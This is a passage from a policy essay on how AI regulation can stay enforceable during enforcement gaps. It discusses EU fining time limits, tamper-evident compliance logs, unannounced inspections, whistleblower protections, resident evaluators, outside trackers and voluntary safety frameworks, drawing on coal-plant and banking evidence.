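The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the time limits for these fines. The Commission has five years from the day of the breach, or from the day it ends if it continues. Requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings all restart the five years, up to a total of ten plus any time the case spends in court. The regulation makes no exception for breaches before August 2026. A breach on 5 August 2025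 would therefore stay within the time limit until August 2030, and possibly until 2035.

But a time limit determines how long a power to fine lasts, not whether it covers conduct from before the power applied. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and a company would surely argue that the same principle protects it. The Commission could answer that the duty was already binding and that the Act had provided for the fine since 2024, so nobody could have been surprised. The Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase these fines, has not decided the point.

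Breaches that continued past 2 August 2026 are much easier to punish, because the Commission can fine the later part without applying its powers retroactively. OpenAI published its late training-data summary for GPT-5.2 just before those powers began, so any fine for the delay would face the full legal objection to retroactive fines. If Anthropic owes a summary for Claude Opus 4.5, which still had none in December, that breach has probably continued into the period when fines apply. A company that understood this had a strong reason to comply by August 2026 but only a weak reason to comply earlier, and the leading developers behaved roughly that way.

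In October 2026 the Commission published a draft with similar time limits, but it does not settle the question either. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the draft covers AI systems the AI Office supervises directly, which are those built into very large platforms or search engines and those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Any of six investigative steps would restart a five-year period, again with a ten-year cap. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The July regulation already applied to the duties attached to the models themselves.

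The Commission has also lowered q by promising patience. In its *General FAQ*, it told companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice that the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith even if they didn't fully implement the code at first. That was reasonable, since the code appeared only three weeks before the duties began, but it makes a fine for those early months less likely.

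Governments can easily give up look-back penalties, as Colorado did when it agreed to a court order protecting past violations from investigation. Legislators could avoid the uncertainty that exists in the EU by stating, on the day a duty starts, that the fine applies from that day even though the regulator can collect it only later. Companies would still give less weight to a fine that is years away. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, an expected fine of €4.5 million due in four years is equivalent to about €3.1 million today, and the managers who saved money by not complying may have left by then.

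The power to punish past breaches is also of little use without evidence of them. Haze around US coal plants rose during the 2018–19 furlough, but an inspector who arrived in February could not measure what a plant had emitted in January.

### Records that wait for the inspector

Those same plants did not clearly emit more of the two gases that sensors kept recording. An automatic record lets the regulator check later what happened while no one was watching, so it raises q even when p is zero.

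Anyone could check compliance with several AI reporting duties years later by comparing timestamps. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to a July 2026 summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most critical incidents and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If software logs a theft on 1 March and the developer reports it on 12 March, the two timestamps would show that the developer missed the EU deadline.

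| Duty | What software could record | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | which tests ran, when, and on which version | whether the tests were hard enough |
| Protecting a model from theft | every access to the weights and every large transfer | whether the defences would stop a skilled thief |
| Reporting incidents | when an alert appeared and when the report went out | whether the event was serious enough to report |
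| Admitting outside evaluators | how many days they had, and with what access | whether they could find the important risks |
| Judging risk acceptable | who approved the release, and when | whether they were right |

The last column contains most of what makes a safety rule worth having. The southwestern thrifts' accounts showed a growing share of risky loans but not which loans were unsound. Similarly, a log of safety tests could show that a developer had cut its testing from three weeks to three days, which is useful, but not whether the remaining tests were any good.

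The EU has part of the legal basis for such arrangements. The July regulation lets the Commission define how, and for how long, a provider shares information in real time through a software connection, but it does not require any provider to set one up. METR reports that developers who signed the code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The period for fines can last ten years, so a company could lawfully delete a record while the Commission could still fine it for the breach.

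The regulated company usually runs the equipment that records its compliance. Karplus, Zhang and Almond, in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO₂ emissions standards in China*, compared smokestack monitors with satellite readings after China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide. Both showed sulphur dioxide falling, but they agreed less well in areas where the limits had tightened most. Plants there had the most to gain from understated readings, though the mismatch alone doesn't prove that anyone tampered with a monitor.

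An AI developer could edit a log. One safeguard is to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code computed from the file, with an outside body. If somebody later changed the file, the fingerprint would no longer match, which would expose the edit. It would not expose a log that was false from the beginning.

For sensors to keep companies compliant, the companies must also expect someone to read the record. This may be why sensors did not prevent the rise in US sulphur dioxide emissions in 2025. In China, Douglas Almond and Shuang Zhang are working with the national inspection programme to test what happens when inspectors receive firms' hourly emissions data. Their sample has 297 firms, according to J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China*.

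### Checks without an appointment

If a regulator visits on 12 days a year and publishes the dates, companies know that the chance of a visit is zero on the other 353 days, as factories near air monitors did. If it picks the days at random and keeps them secret, the chance is about 3.3 percent every day. If a company saves €10,000 for each day it switches a safeguard off, a fine of about €304,000 would remove the expected profit under random visits, but no fine would deter it on the 353 days without visits if the dates were published.

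In 2016 and 2017 China's central government sent environmental inspectors to one group of cities after another for about a month at a time, and polluters could tell when they had gone. Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, matched the timing of these visits with frequent pollution readings at coal power plants. Sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by 25 to 27 percent while the inspectors were in town, then returned to their earlier level within about two months.

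The plants had chosen measures they could easily reverse. They cut both emissions and electricity production during the inspections, and afterwards their activity rose above its earlier level, so they may have been catching up on postponed output. Letting citizens file complaints during the crackdown did not make it more effective in the long run. Pollution returned earlier at state-owned plants that answered to the central government than at those that answered to the city. City officials may have kept some pressure on their own plants after the central teams left, but the difference could have other causes.

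Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reported a more favourable result in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*. Across whole cities, some of the improvement in air quality from the first round of inspections lasted, mainly for sulphur dioxide and coarser particles. City air also reflects many smaller polluters, and a workshop that closes during a crackdown may never reopen, whereas a power plant can restore its old settings. This could explain why the two results differ, though neither study establishes it.

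Both are evidence that an intensive visit does not keep a large plant compliant once it has visibly ended. They are weaker evidence about surprise, because a team that stays for a month is hard to miss. Random visits might work better if companies believed another team could arrive soon, because a team's departure would then not signal that it was safe to break the rules.

AI regulators have only part of this tool. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its weights and everything the provider's own employees can see, but it must issue a formal decision with a deadline, which gives the provider notice. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. The provider then knows that an evaluation is happening but not what the evaluators are asking, which makes it harder to prepare the model. A regulator can also test a released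 model through an ordinary customer account without telling anyone.

The EU already makes surprise visits to offices in other fields. The law firm Sorainen (2026) describes an unannounced inspection of the shopping platform Temu in Ireland in December 2025, under the rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for documents and information, so a surprise visit doesn't guarantee cooperation. The AI Act now includes powers to inspect the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. For models, the Future of Life Institute lists powers to request information, conduct evaluations and order measures, but doesn't mention entering a building.

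Unannounced checks can't help when all the inspectors have been sent home. Even in normal times, these checks need skilled staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the EU AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Access at short notice is also a security risk, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights could leak them.

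### Employees and resident evaluators

Employees are still at work when the regulator is absent. If a company expects that one of them might report a breach, p stays above zero during a lapse, or at least q does, because an official can later read a report filed during the lapse.

The AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. SB 53 goes further by protecting them from retaliation by their employer. According to METR, it protects California-based staff who assess or manage risk if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, their supervisors or colleagues with authority over risk. The law also protects any California-based employee who reports a violation of SB 53. Developers must tell the relevant staff about these rights and let them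 raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

METR's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators, such as those OpenAI's three dismissed safety employees allegedly gave information to. An employee who thinks an auditor is getting an incomplete picture may therefore be safer going to the attorney general than to the auditor. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. It also bars retaliation for good-faith disclosures without naming who may receive them, which METR thinks might protect an employee who goes to the press.

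The EU's whistleblowing directive also leaves a geographic gap. It protects people whose employment contracts fall under EU law, but many who build frontier models work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can fill in the AI Office's form, but European law may not protect them if their employer finds out.

There is little evidence yet on how well these arrangements work. OpenAI had not made public most of the incidents it described to California's investigators, which suggests that employees could reveal a lot. But whistleblowing depends on someone risking their career, and staff who hold valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet. Whistleblowers also have to recognise a breach, which is harder if the company's framework is vague.

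In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation on frontier developers that includes evaluators who work inside the laboratories. A resident evaluator could notice a shortened test or an unreported incident as it happened, including during training and internal use, which release-day assessments miss. Watching for problems would be part of the job, so the evaluator would not have to betray an employer to report one.

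Whether such evaluators would keep doing their job during a lapse depends mostly on who pays them. If they are ordinary government employees, a shutdown sends them home too. If the developer pays them directly, it can put pressure on those who criticize it. Paying them through an independent body, funded by a compulsory levy on developers, would avoid the first problem and reduce the second. The supervisors of the southwestern thrifts restrained lending even though the thrifts paid for them, which is mildly encouraging evidence that industry-funded oversight can work. Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may also come to share its view of which risks are acceptable.

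### Outsiders with a web browser

Researchers and journalists can keep checking compliance without the regulator's permission or budget. They can count training-data summaries, compare versions of a safety framework and test a released model through an ordinary account. During the EU's year without enforcement, they produced nearly all the public evidence about compliance.

Outsiders cannot see which tests a developer ran and left unpublished, how well it guards its models, or what its unreleased models do. The law determines much of what they can see. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send a state office quarterly summaries of risks from internal AI use. METR explains that under the EU code, a developer sends its framework and model reports to the AI Office and has to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. If regulators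 stopped reading these documents, outsiders could take over part of the work in California but much less of it in Europe.

Trackers work mainly through R, so they improve formal compliance more than substantive compliance. They are also small teams that can lose their own funding. A company that has already survived one critical article may care less about the next.

Outsiders have some routes for turning an observation into an official case. The Future of Life Institute describes three under the AI Act:

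- A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.
- A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a formal alert by majority vote, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.
- A member of the public can complain to a national authority, which can ask the Commission to act. It is not yet clear whether such a complaint can concern a model rather than a finished AI system.

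All three depend on a regulator to act. The two-week deadline makes it harder for the Office to stay silent, but it can still decide to do nothing. A citizen in a country without a designated authority also has no obvious place to send the complaint.

### What happens to a company's own promises

Many of the documents that trackers compare began as voluntary promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when such promises improve behaviour, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly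 less likely to follow through.

Facilities chose whether to make a commitment and regulators chose which ones to watch, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of company involved. The finding about poor records still counts against the hope that self-regulation can fill a gap in enforcement, because the companies that most need to improve are the least likely to do so after making a commitment. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's own motives but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

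Voluntary safety frameworks at AI companies meet one of the two favourable conditions. Most developers wrote their first framework before any law required one, so at least some of them probably intended to follow it. The other condition, surveillance, has been missing, since developers could revise their frameworks with little official scrutiny. In Zhu's collection, far more commitments were weakened than strengthened. Competition may explain much of this weakening, but Short and Toffel's result would also lead us to expect it. If monitoring lapsed, careful developers might well keep following their frameworks while careless ones gradually stopped, and a reader comparing the published texts might not be able to tell them apart.

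SB 53 makes a developer's framework legally binding, which adds a threat of fines but little surveillance. Illinois will add more surveillance from 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. The auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. These audits would continue even in a year when state officials weren't watching, as long as developers still expected a penalty for skipping them. METR stresses that the auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. Independent audits under New York's hiring law were often superficial, and hardly anyone checked them.
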